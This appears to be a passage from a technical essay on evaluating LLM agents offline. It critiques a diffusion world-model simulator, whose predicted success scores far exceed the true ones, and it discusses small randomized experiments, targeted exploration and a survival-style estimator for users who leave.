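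A new model's first reply changes what happens next, so running it on stored prompts doesn't show how a longer task would end. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* trains a simulator on logged tasks. The new agent takes an action, the simulator generates a compressed version of what the agent would see next, and the two alternate until the simulator predicts that the task has ended. The simulator learns its own representation of each observation, because a general-purpose representation may place two texts close together when they differ only by a negation.

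The tests covered question answering, science tasks, household tasks and online shopping, with 256 to 744 logged runs per simulator. To create agents of varying quality, the researchers replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of an agent's actions with random ones. The simulator's ranking of these versions had an average correlation of 0.82 with the true ranking, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average for importance weighting was −0.61. Most of these correlations use only five points, and for one household agent the 95% interval ran from −0.91 to 1.00. Ranking an agent against degraded copies of itself is also easier than choosing between two good models.

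The predicted scores themselves were far off.

| Task | True score, no random actions | Predicted | True score, all actions random | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.165 | 0.508 | 0.065 | 0.364 |
| Science | 0.141 | 0.589 | 0.016 | 0.478 |
| Household (later agent) | 0.250 | 0.792 | 0.000 | 0.778 |
| Shopping | 0.073 | 0.484 | 0.032 | 0.458 |

The agent that acted at random never succeeded at the household tasks, but the simulator scored it 0.778. Cumulative incidence is an absolute probability, so a method that only ranks policies can't estimate it.

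Instead of assuming positivity, the method assumes that the simulator correctly predicts what follows actions that are rare or absent in the log. The paper doesn't test agents whose actions fall completely outside the log. The computing time is moderate. Each simulator takes 30 to 90 minutes to train on one graphics processor, and all the experiments together took about 300 processor-hours. But the method requires gradients through the new model, so a company can't use it for a model it reaches only through an ordinary API.

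### Randomizing on purpose

None of these methods models users who leave. Kiyohara and colleagues simulate one reaction to one sentence. Landesberg and Narayan grade single replies, as do Xiang and colleagues. The world model predicts when a task ends, but its tasks have no user who might give up first. A company could add exits to a simulator, but would have to infer from the old log how people react to replies they never saw.

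The alternative is to show the new replies to some real users. In Jin and Syrgkanis's work, a small randomized experiment dealt with confounding, and such an experiment also restores positivity. If a company has 100,000 conversations a month and randomly assigns 2% of them to the new model, each of those 2,000 conversations gets a weight of 50. The effective sample size is still 2,000 because the weights are equal. For a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points. The drawback is that 2,000 conversations go to a model whose performance with users is still unknown.

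If the log already covers part of the new policy, the experiment can be smaller. In *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021) use live exploration only for actions that the log doesn't support and learn about the others from the log. In the example where the old assistant never asked about tangled problems, the company would need to experiment only on those. It could ask a question in 200 tangled conversations chosen at random. If 40% succeeded, the standard error for tangled problems would be 3.5 points. Tangled problems are half of the total, so this would add only 1.7 points of error to the overall estimate.

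The company should randomly choose the model once per conversation and record the probability of that choice. The weight is then a single known number instead of a product over tokens or turns. Real users can give up before reaching a solution, and the weighted Aalen-Johansen estimator accounts for this by estimating the cumulative incidence of both solutions and exits under the new model.

Some gaps in the logs should remain. A company can't responsibly answer a random share of dangerous requests to measure the harm, so experts have to assess such answers without showing them to users. Randomization also provides no information about customers whose conversations the company may not store, unless some of them agree to let it keep a record.
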